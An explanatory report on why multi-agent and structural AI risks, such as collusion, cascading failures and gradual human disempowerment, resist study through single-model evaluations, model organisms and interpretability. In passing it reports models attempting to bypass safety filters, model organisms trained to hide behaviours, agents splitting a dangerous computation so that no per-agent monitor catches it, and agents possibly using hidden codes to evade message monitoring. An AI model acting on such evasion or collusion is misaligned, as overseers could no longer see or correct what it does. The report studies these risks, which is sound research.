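# Why multipolar and structural AI risks are hard to study with AI safety's usual methods

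## What multipolar and structural AI risks are

A multipolar AI risk comes from the interaction of many AI systems or actors, none of which controls the outcome. A structural AI risk comes from the incentives and institutions around AI, which can cause harm without an accident or a malicious user. Many risks are both. For example, if rival firms cut their safety testing because each fears that the others will release first, the harm comes from their incentives, and no single firm controls the outcome. Much research on the dangers of AI starts instead from a single capable model that acquires aims its makers did not intend and acts on them.

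"Multipolar" is the older of the two terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* features multipolar scenarios, which the Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines as those where no single AI or agent takes over the world. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which humanity still dies out as a result of AI, though no single person or machine is the cause.

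### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, people who worried about AI commonly sorted its dangers into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. Misuse is harm from a person who uses a working system for a bad purpose, for example to fake a politician's voice. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this scheme considers only the person or machine nearest the harm, which is the last link in what is often a much longer causal chain.

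Zwetsloot and Dafoe use nuclear deterrence as an example. Two nuclear states can leave each other alone as long as each is confident that it could absorb a first strike and still hit back, because then neither gains by attacking. That confidence depends on keeping some of the weapons hard to find. Suppose that AI makes it much easier to search sensor data, so that one state might be able to locate the other's submarines and missiles. The second state only has to fear that this has happened for its leaders to face a choice in a crisis between firing early and perhaps losing the ability to fire at all. Even leaders who want only to defend their country feel this pressure. The risk of nuclear war rises although the data analysis works as designed, nobody has bad intentions, and no AI need take part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible the scenario is. They also draw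 a parallel, which historians dispute, with 1914, when interlocking railway schedules forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so may have helped to bring on a war that few of them wanted.

A useful test for structural risk is whether the harm would go away if one person had behaved better. It often would if the cause were a careless engineer or a terrorist, but a structural risk would remain about as dangerous, because somebody else in the same position would have done much the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process" is essentially the same idea, a process that continues regardless of which actors take part.

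Structure also shapes how people build AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

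That case was partly an accident and partly a structural failure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, recommends treating structure as a perspective on any risk rather than as a separate category. On that view, it makes more sense to ask how far a given risk would fall if the actors' incentives changed than to ask what share of AI risk is structural. This is much harder to measure than a crash rate because it means comparing the actual world with one where the incentives are different.

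### Failures among AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions with tools over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, describes the basic loop. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools (running code, searching the web, editing a file), observes the result, and repeats the process. A company that runs every agent in a system can change any part of that system. But once its agents deal with those of suppliers, customers and strangers, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls cover.

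The standard classification of such failures, from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), sorts them by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle. They trained a second copy on Indian rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, even though each correctly followed its own country's convention. Without the special training, they failed in 2 of 40. Hammond and colleagues expect more capable systems to solve many such problems by communicating, except when there is no time to do so.

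*Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals reach a worse outcome than they needed to. Formally, some other outcome would have made at least one party better off and nobody worse off. War is one example, but conflict can also be much smaller. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This works well for one diner, but if everyone's assistant does it, nobody can get a table.

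*Collusion* is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusted prices to competitors' behaviour and other data. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets with more than one. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to keep prices high. But the evidence consists of prices, which don't show how the algorithms arrived at them.

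All of these are population-level outcomes, meaning results produced by a whole group of interacting actors, such as congestion, a price crash or a norm. They are easy to miss when each actor is examined alone. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other priced a biology textbook at $24 million. This can happen if, for example, one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 25% more. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, in every round, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds. Someone who inspected only one of the programs would find just an ordinary discount or mark-up.

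### Gradual disempowerment

The examples so far are mostly quick and local. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow, global one, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation in them. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI to deceive anyone or seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that large institutions serve people tolerably well, though far from perfectly. They attribute this partly to deliberate control, since people vote, strike, and take their business elsewhere, but they put more weight on the fact that institutions cannot run without people.

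People mostly produce things for other people and earn wages that let them buy things. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has accounted for around 60% of GDP for over a century. Ideas and customs have depended on human minds to survive, so a custom that ruined the people who followed it tended to disappear with them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave governments a reason to educate their populations and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police who might refuse an order.

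AI reduces the need for people in each case. If machines do most of the work, households no longer get most of their money from wages, and firms have less reason to make what households want. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of a culture, an idea can keep spreading even if it harms people. A government that taxes AI companies and automates its police has less need to care what its citizens think.

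People would let this happen because early adopters benefit from it. *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, imagines a trading firm that uses AI to beat its competitors, who then copy it. Some years later in this scenario, a board overrules its AI's advice and sees the company's share price drop. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to face similar pressure because they fear falling behind other states.

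The last part of the argument is that losing influence in one domain makes people more likely to lose it in others, so a healthy institution can't be counted on to rescue a failing one. For example, if wages vanish, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. This would turn the economic problem into a political one, because the state would have a power over people that it lacked before. Companies that gain from automation can also spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

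Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could end in either a relative or an absolute form. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice because GDP could grow quickly throughout, and many of the systems concerned have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

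This argument relies heavily on the claim that institutions behave well because they depend on people, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody has seen that dependence removed. Their nearest evidence is the "rentier state", a country that lives on oil or similar income instead of taxes and tends to answer less to its citizens. But rentier states test only the loss of dependence on taxpayers, since their ministries and armies still need people to run them. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, so losing one kind of dependence does not always make a state less accountable.

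Another doubt is that if each AI system faithfully does what its owner wants, the owners could tell their systems to look after people, and it is not obvious why that would stop. The reply is that an owner who spends on anything besides growth may lose to one who does not, and that preventing this takes an agreement among rivals, which no single well-behaved system can supply. The disadvantage could be crippling or trivial, and the argument includes no estimate of its size. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about how likely these scenarios are, and lists among the counterarguments that advanced AI might help people solve the problem.

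### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between two routes to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. In the decisive route, the catastrophe is abrupt and has one identifiable source, typically a superintelligent system with the wrong goal. In the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

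The routes differ in how damage spreads. A superintelligence could reach every part of the world's infrastructure unopposed. On the accumulative route, different AI systems each disturb some part of society, and these disturbances amplify one another. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which disinformation, surveillance, insecure devices and mass unemployment have already eroded trust and stability. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. A more stable society might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, governments cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

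Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment. It ends in a visible breakdown, whereas in gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, everything may keep functioning but serve people less and less. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that such a tangled process is too hard to track or predict, and replies that its complexity calls for better monitoring and for simulations of how the risks combine. This is a fair answer to someone who would rather ignore the problem, but it also implies that much of the necessary monitoring does not yet exist.

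### The methods in question

AI safety has three well-established ways of studying models by experiment. A single-model evaluation measures what one AI system can do, or tends to do, in a fixed setting. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a suspected failure so that they can study it. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to find out why it behaves as it does. With all three, researchers have to consider external validity, which is how well a finding from one setting holds in the setting they care about. For example, a model that behaves well alone in a test may not behave well in a market full of other models.

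Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, that the vast majority of safety research concerns a single system, and that multi-agent risks are underappreciated and understudied. They attributed this neglect to two causes: advanced multi-agent systems were still rare, and making even one system safe was difficult. This report examines the claim that multipolar and structural risks are also neglected partly because the field's usual methods cannot be used to study them.

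## What tests of a single model can and cannot show about populations

Most experiments that use single-model evaluations, model organisms or interpretability have the same basic structure. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a study of whether certain training methods amplify or suppress bad behaviour, describes it. The experimenter chooses a distribution D of prompts and an indicator M, which is 1 if a model's output is misaligned and 0 otherwise. The experimenter then runs the model on prompts drawn from D and averages M to get a failure rate.

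A population causes problems for both D and M. For example, two Amazon sellers' programs priced a textbook at $24 million. No single quote was the failure, so M could not detect it until someone looked at both sellers over many rounds. Each program's input was the other's output, so D depended on who else was selling the book, which a tester could not have fixed in advance.

### Evaluations

In an evaluation, testers hold the setting fixed, vary the prompts and the model, and count how often the model does something they have defined as bad. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5. A system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model, and this one covers biological weapons, hacking, harmful requests in single messages and long conversations, and the model's behaviour as an agent. Many of the results are comparisons. Opus 5.5 did slightly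 worse than its predecessor, Opus 5, on single harmful requests, better in long conversations about biological weapons, and at least about as well on every reported test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

Such results support a claim about one model on prompts like the tested ones. For populations, they support only an estimate of how many individual failures to expect. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. At that rate, a million responses would contain fewer than 100 such attempts on average, even if the attempts cluster, because averages add up whether or not events are independent. But we can't tell from the rate whether those attempts would be spread over a year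 or all happen in the same minute.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), nine of which deal mainly with multi-agent risks. All nine use sandboxes (contained environments with no effect on the outside world) and restrict the agents' tools. None tests cascading failures or long-run coordination in systems that people actually use. This gap could matter a good deal, because Li and colleagues also found that benchmarks with more realistic environments report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that test similar risks.

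### Model organisms

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic proposed model organisms as a new branch of alignment research. They argued that there was almost no strong evidence for or against the most worrying failures, such as a model deceiving its overseers, partly because these failures require several abilities at once. They planned to break AI takeover scenarios into components, train models that show each component, and then combine the components into a full demonstration. In one proposed experiment, a model would learn that its human evaluator likes short answers and knows no Spanish. After training the model to please this evaluator, the researchers would ask it for a Spanish translation and check whether it gives a short, incorrect one.

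In these tests, researchers mainly vary the training, and what a failure shows depends on how much they had to steer the model toward it. Training the failure in directly shows only that it is possible, while seeing it emerge under ordinary training, despite developers' efforts to avoid it, is evidence that it is likely. Researchers can also use a model with a known fault to test methods of detection and repair.

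Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used model organisms for that last purpose. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator used only ordinary chat, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied texts for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58%.

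The comparison between tools is convincing because the experimenters planted the fault themselves and so know the right answer. With a population-level outcome, there may be no fault to plant in any single model. Researchers could train a model to fix prices and learn something about catching price-fixers. But a program that adds a fixed mark-up to its rival's price can contribute to a runaway price without a planted fault, and an assistant that books too many tables doesn't need one either. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, in which harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions, so even an investigator with a complete record finds no decisive step.

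Tests in simulated workplaces also depend on an individual agent doing something wrong. Anthropic says its case studies from summer 2026 were meant to find "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models", such as an agent that alters records or hides a code change. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any such act. Researchers could instead use a whole group of agents as the model organism and set it up to collude or to spread an error. They would then have to reproduce the market or network as well as the model, and the realism of their result would depend on both.

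### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers compare a model's internal activity across situations, or alter that activity, to find out what drives its behaviour. They currently use these methods to check, among other things, whether models notice that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the forum user cheema (2026), examines this use for Claude Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's behavioural audit of the model, an investigator used interpretability tools to review transcripts, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Some 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the behaviour, or in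 which direction. Even for one model, then, identifying an internal state is far from enough to predict behaviour.

Tools that read or modify a model's internals are also still weak. In the *AuditBench* experiments, they raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, and made little difference on average for models trained on example conversations.

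Even perfect tools for interpreting a single model would not be enough to show how several models behave together. Complete insight into one of the Amazon programs would reveal only its own pricing rule, but the price kept rising because of how the two rules combined. Interpretability has more to offer where intention matters. Prices alone could not show how the algorithms at the German petrol stations had come to keep margins high. If future pricing agents are language models that investigators can inspect, their internals might help to distinguish a plan to avoid competition from a habit that happens to have the same effect.

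### Two populations with the same score

Suppose that 100 agents do the same job on the same day, and that a single-model evaluation has accurately measured each agent's chance of failing as 1%. That figure alone does not determine how likely it is that ten or more will fail together.

If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k agents fail that day is C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of 100. Summing this from k = 10 to k = 100 gives the chance that at least 10 fail, which is about 0.000000076, or 8 in 100 million. If all 100 agents instead share one flaw, and a trigger that occurs on 1% of days sets it off in all of them, the chance that all 100 fail on a given day is 1%.

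| | Independent failures | One shared flaw and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given agent fails | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one agent fails | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | 8 in 100 million | 1% |

The shared flaw makes days with any failure much rarer, but it makes a day with a mass failure about 130,000 times more likely. If society can absorb one failure at a time but not a hundred at once, the population with the shared flaw is far more dangerous, even though its agents have the same score as those in the other population.

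Real agents will fall somewhere in between, but even a small share of common failures makes a large difference. Suppose that 95% of each agent's failures are independent, and that the rest come from a trigger that occurs one day in a thousand and makes each agent fail with probability one half. Each agent still fails 1% of the time. But on a trigger day about 50 of the 100 agents fail, so the chance of ten or more failures on any given day is about 1 in 1,000, about 13,000 times what it would be if all failures were independent.

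Tests of a single model can partly show whether its copies could fail together. By running each prompt many times, testers can distinguish a model that fails at random from one that always fails on the same 1% of prompts, whose copies could all fail at once. Whether they do depends on facts about deployment, namely how many agents use the model and whether the trigger reaches them all at the same time, as a market price would and one customer's odd request would not. Reid and colleagues note that a workforce of people who think independently has no equivalent of one flaw copied across every worker, and that on the open internet no single organisation can see how many other agents run on the same model. Finance and epidemiology have their own measures of this kind of dependence.

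### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, proved that there is no exact scheme for keeping interactions safe by certifying agents one at a time and letting only certified agents meet.

The proof uses two types of agent. A sender sends its partner one number and stops. A receiver waits for a number and runs a dangerous program if the number matches its own. Each is safe alone, because a sender never runs the program and a receiver never gets a message. A pair is dangerous exactly when it consists of a sender and a receiver with the same number. Suppose there were a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe if and only if both members are on it. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both must be on the list. The same is true of sender 2 and receiver 1. But then the list approves sender 1 and receiver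 1, which together run the dangerous program, so no such list can exist.

The receiver is deliberately rigged, and a tester who sent it enough numbers might trigger it. Another construction by Franco and Gershenson avoids this problem by splitting a dangerous computation into two harmless programs, one for each agent. The first agent passes its result to the second. Neither agent ever requests a dangerous program, whatever messages it receives, so a monitor that saw only one agent would allow either agent's request even if it could recognise every dangerous program. A monitor that read both agents' records could in principle detect the combined computation, but the agents may belong to different companies.

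These proofs show that something can happen, but not how often it does. They also don't rule out a cautious list, because the list they show to be impossible has to admit every harmless pair. A stricter list could, for example, bar any agent that runs programs in response to a stranger's message, though it would also exclude many agents that would have done no harm.

*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) describes a less contrived possibility, in which agents that would not spread misinformation on their own still produce a cascade that amplifies a false belief. Controlled experiments have started to measure such differences between single agents and teams. Reid and colleagues recommend putting all the agents in a controlled environment and testing the whole system over many rounds. This is the right way to look for behavior that tests of single agents miss, but it requires a lot of testing, because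 the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents and testers must repeat each run to get reliable statistics.

### Four further obstacles

Even an accurate test of the whole system can become out of date after deployment, because agents change the environment they were tested in. Suppose a booking assistant passes its tests when reservations are free. Once thousands of people use it, restaurants start to demand deposits, and an assistant that reserves ten tables now spends its user's money. Safety measures can have a similar effect. Reid and colleagues warn that monitoring agents' messages may pressure the agents to communicate in hidden codes, which would make the monitoring unreliable.

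Testing a model also doesn't show how many copies of it will run, because that depends on the incentives of customers and competitors. For example, a careful assistant might fail 0.1% of the time and have 99% of the market, while a reckless one fails 5% of the time but gets more done, so its use grows 10% faster each month. The reckless assistant would reach half the market in about four years. By then the average failure rate would have risen from about 0.15% to 2.55%, even though neither model had changed and every test result was still correct. Agents that can create successors can undergo selection even without customers. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) argues that an agent that is safe in isolation can found a population that breaks a collective limit.

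Tests of a single model are also short compared with how long some risks take to develop. The *AuditBench* investigator had to give its answer after writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while gradual disempowerment, if it happens, would take years or decades. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, so any particular model is likely to be obsolete long before such a process ends. Researchers can speed up a simulation of AI agents, but they can speed up a parliament, a school system or a generation of workers only by replacing them with a model of some kind, and the result then depends on that model.

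The last obstacle is that there is only one society and no control group. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent trials without a failure, but a society provides only one trial. *AuditBench* uses the unmodified Llama model as a control, but there is no second society that is identical except that it never adopted AI. Comparisons between countries or firms can help, but countries and firms trade with each other and often use the same models, so what one of them adopts also affects the others. In causal inference, this problem is called interference.

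### Where safer models do make a safer population

The strongest reply is that improving individual models still reduces collective risk. Reid and colleagues, who stress the limits of single-agent testing, point out that many multi-agent failures spread or amplify the failures of single agents. They regard single-agent evaluations as necessary but not sufficient, even in open environments.

Lowering each model's failure rate can limit the risk of harms that consist of many individual failures, even if those failures aren't independent. If 100 agents each fail 1% of the time, the average number of failures is one. If ten or more agents failed together more than 10% of the time, the average would be above one, so the risk of that happening is at most 10%, however the failures are related. Cutting each agent's failure rate to 0.01% lowers this limit to 0.1%. Single-model work can provide this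 guarantee as long as the failure rate measured in testing still holds in deployment.

It does require knowing which models are safer. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks agreed on how to rank them. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks cover different risks, but a developer who improves a model's score on one benchmark cannot assume the model has become a safer component in general.

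Shared models also reduce some risks. If most agents are copies of a few models, a developer who finds a flaw can fix it in every copy at once. Copies may also coordinate better. In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, the two copies of GPT-3.5 seldom failed until the researchers trained them on different countries' rules. But shared models also produce the 1% chance of total failure in the calculation above. Whether sharing helps overall depends on which is the greater danger, agents getting in each other's way or agents making the same mistake at once.

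The reply is weakest for harms in which no agent fails by its own standard, such as the restaurant problem. Better dispositions can help even there. If everyone used an assistant that never held more than one reservation per evening, the problem would be solved, and a single-model evaluation could easily check that the assistant follows this rule. But that evaluation could not have shown that the rule was needed, because one assistant that makes extra reservations causes little trouble. Showing the need requires studying what happens when everyone uses such an assistant. The rule also makes the assistant less convenient for each user, so a rival without it would attract customers. The rule is therefore most likely to last if a few developers supply nearly all the assistants and agree to keep it, or if restaurants or regulators enforce it on everyone.

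## Whether lack of method explains the neglect

Tests of a single model cannot show how a population of models behaves, but this limitation may not be why so few researchers study populations. Some researchers doubt that the risks are large, and others work for employers who would gain little from the research. How much neglect there is to explain depends on how small the field is.

### How much research there is

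The newest count by research area comes from Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, who used language models to classify 69,290 papers from their titles and abstracts. Ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics had accepted these papers between 2020 and 2025. Silva counted 2,182 as safety papers and gave each one main topic. Some of the topics were:

| Main topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
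|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | 0.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 6 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | 3 | 0.1% |

Multi-agent safety is clearly a small topic, but the table has more papers on it than on deception, one of the field's best-known worries. One likely reason the count for deception is so low is that Silva left out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, so Anthropic's system cards, for example, would not count. The table is therefore good evidence that conferences publish little on multi-agent safety, but only weak evidence that the field neglects it more than other risks.

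The count is even less informative about structural risk. Silva deliberately defined safety narrowly, centring it on misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and none of the 19 safety topics is structural risk or gradual disempowerment. Some work on these subjects may be among the 21 papers on policy and governance, or among those Silva classed as ethics.

Silva also found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, while about 1% use data from human participants and 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems. We would expect this pattern if researchers choose questions that a computer can score. But machine learning conferences favour such work in general, and 69% of the ethics papers also use automated metrics.

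Multi-agent research seems less rare in the narrower literature on validating AI agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) reviews 262 papers from this literature and classes 47 of them, or 18%, as multi-agent. Most of these rely on benchmarks. Only 14 of the 262 deal with behaviour over time, which would matter most for a slow process such as gradual disempowerment.

People also discuss some structural risks much more than they experiment on them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of papers where AI safety and AI ethics engage with each other, found only six papers on the theme that individually safe systems may not be safe together. The idea that racing makes safety a collective-action problem came up in roughly 14% to 16% of papers, regardless of how the two fields were engaging. An author can argue about a race between companies without building anything.

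*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, gives the only estimate of staff numbers, a guess that no more than fifty people worldwide study emergent multi-agent failures full-time.

### How experts rank these risks

If experts thought these risks were minor, that alone would explain the small amount of research. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

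The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took additional precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. On average, they gave dangerous AI capabilities 21.5%, concentration of power 18%, and competition among developers or states 16.6%, which is about the same as misaligned AI at roughly 17%. Concentration of power and competition were both among the five risks with the highest average severity.

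When the experts assumed that companies and governments would take cost-effective precautions, their estimate for competition fell to 7%, but their estimate for the concentration of power fell only to 11%. Saeri and colleagues say that safeguards built into models cannot fix the structural causes of such risks, which they think competition policy, labour protections and governance should address.

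These probabilities should not be taken literally. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and they had no track record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the severity scale may suit security threats better than gradual social change. Still, the ranking makes it hard to argue that experts in general regard structural risks as trivial.

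The survey is less informative about multi-agent risk. The 109 participants who claimed expertise in it disagreed about what kind of risk it is. One thought that interacting agents mostly make other risks worse and pose little separate danger. Another feared that people would come to depend on millions of agents whose combined behaviour nobody understands, and would then be unable to switch them off.

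Saeri and colleagues did not ask how much progress people could make on each risk (its tractability). This omission matters here because, if lack of method explains the neglect, researchers can believe a risk is serious and still avoid it when they see no way to make progress.

### The case that method matters

Some alignment researchers accuse their own field of "streetlighting". The word comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. Suppose one newcomer spends a few months on a hard problem, gets nowhere and leaves, while another chooses an easier problem, publishes results and gets more funding. If this happens often enough, most of the field will end up working on easy problems, even if nobody thinks they are more important.

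The effect can be large. Imagine that 100 newcomers split evenly between a tractable topic and an intractable one. Each year, 80% of those on the tractable topic stay, compared with 20% of those on the intractable one. After three years, about 26 people remain on the tractable topic (50 × 0.8³) and, on average, fewer than one remains on the intractable one (50 × 0.2³).

The critics who make this charge mainly complain that researchers avoid the hardest parts of aligning a single very capable system. If they are right, researchers should neglect harder problems more, whether a problem involves one model or many. But some experiments on groups of models are easy. Hammond and colleagues needed only two copies of an old language model to test clashing driving conventions. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the shortage of small multi-agent experiments well, though it better explains the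 lack of experiments on whole economies.

A related argument divides safety problems into legible and illegible ones. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would probably hold back a model until someone solved it. They may release a model despite an illegible problem because they never recognised the danger. Researchers and funders often find the same problems obscure, so these get less research. On this view, making an illegible problem legible could be almost as valuable as solving it, while solving a legible one might just bring forward the release of a model that is dangerous in other ways.

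Experiments could help with this, since it is easier to show an official a simulated market crash than to explain why a market might crash. But the argument assumes that leaders wait for solutions to the problems they understand, and several alignment researchers object that companies already release models with well-known flaws. Legibility is also not the main obstacle for every structural risk. Companies race even though it is easy to explain why racing might lead them to cut corners on safety.

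The most direct evidence that lack of method explains the neglect comes from researchers' accounts of their own choices. One alignment researcher found the argument for gradual disempowerment important and could not refute it, but had many ideas for technical alignment and none for disempowerment. This researcher also admitted to feeling an urge to dismiss the problem, because that would justify continuing the alignment work. Another said they worked on the goals of individual AI systems, rather than on how competing groups will use them, because they had nothing intelligent to say about the competition. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, has called testbeds the bottleneck in that area.

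Two people are a small sample, and they lacked any idea of what to do about the problem, not just an experimental method. A good simulation might have given them a place to start, but so might a convincing economic model or a policy proposal.

### Incentives, habits and doubts

The leading AI companies plan to rely on their influence over technology, and it is unclear whether that influence would help much against gradual disempowerment. Their researchers therefore have little professional reason to study a problem that could remain even if the company's alignment work succeeds. Outside the companies, careers and grants also centre on technical alignment. Few funding programmes suit work that combines economics, political science and machine learning, and one researcher on disempowerment guessed that fewer than ten economists took the subject seriously.

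The benefits of the research are also widely shared. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes this point about "accumulation risk", an insurers' term for many losses that arrive together. Everyone would gain from a good model of how AI agents fail at the same time, but no single company would gain enough to pay for it. By contrast, a developer that stops its own model from deceiving people gets a better product. This explanation fits the Delphi results well. Only nine participants worked at frontier AI companies, so the survey mostly shows the worries of people outside the companies that decide what much of the field works on.

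Habit may also help explain the neglect. For a time, influential members of the online rationalist community, where much early discussion of AI risk took place, avoided talking about competition over AI because they feared this would encourage companies and governments to fight over whose values the technology would serve. Some had also grown impatient with people who answered every warning about extinction by asking who would control the AI, and came to see that question as a distraction. A general dislike of politics reinforced the avoidance, as did the mathematical habit of starting with the simplest case, here one AI system serving one person.

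This history is plausible, but it is unclear how much neglect it produced. One alignment researcher replied that the same community thought about interacting AI systems far more than other AI researchers did. The researcher roughly guessed that 10% to 20% of the community's work was on this topic, compared with under 2% of the 2020 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Companies and governments also now compete openly, which removes the original reason for silence, so the habit could only persist through inertia.

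Other researchers expect to leave the problem to future AI. They say that if alignment succeeds, aligned systems will work out how to keep people in control, and if it fails, gradual disempowerment will hardly matter. But AI can change institutions before it is superhuman. By the time a system exists that could solve the problem, the companies and governments that will decide whom it serves may already depend much less on people.

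The doubts about the risk itself are more fundamental. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that describes itself as very rough, accepts that most people could lose influence but questions whether everyone would. It guesses that a world where engineers have solved alignment and all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The reasoning covers the same three domains as Kulveit and colleagues' argument:

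- In the economy, people would lose their wages, but some would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages of their own, governments could tax most of that income and give it to people.
- In culture, AI might produce nearly everything, but people with money would still decide what sells. Those who chose harmful ideas would visibly do badly, and others would avoid copying them.
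- In politics, the heads of a few states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. A few dozen people who deal with one another repeatedly should be able to agree on limits.

The notes also include a more charitable version of the disempowerment argument, set in a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of smaller firms. In this scenario, using slightly misaligned AI gives a competitive advantage, and people adopt beliefs that excuse it. Those who stay cautious use less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks. The author found this version more convincing than expected.

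Researchers should study different topics depending on whether a small elite keeps control or nobody does, even though the difference matters little in practice to someone without capital or office. If rule by a few people is the likely outcome, coups, monopolies and taxation deserve most of the attention. The Delphi results are compatible with this position, since concentration of power ranked near the top.

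*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also gives a reason to postpone the work. A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, whereas a slow process would produce evidence along the way, and people could use better AI to deal with it. Waiting makes sense if the process is visible and reversible, but relative disempowerment might be irreversible, and rising GDP could hide it.

### Worry that nothing can dispel

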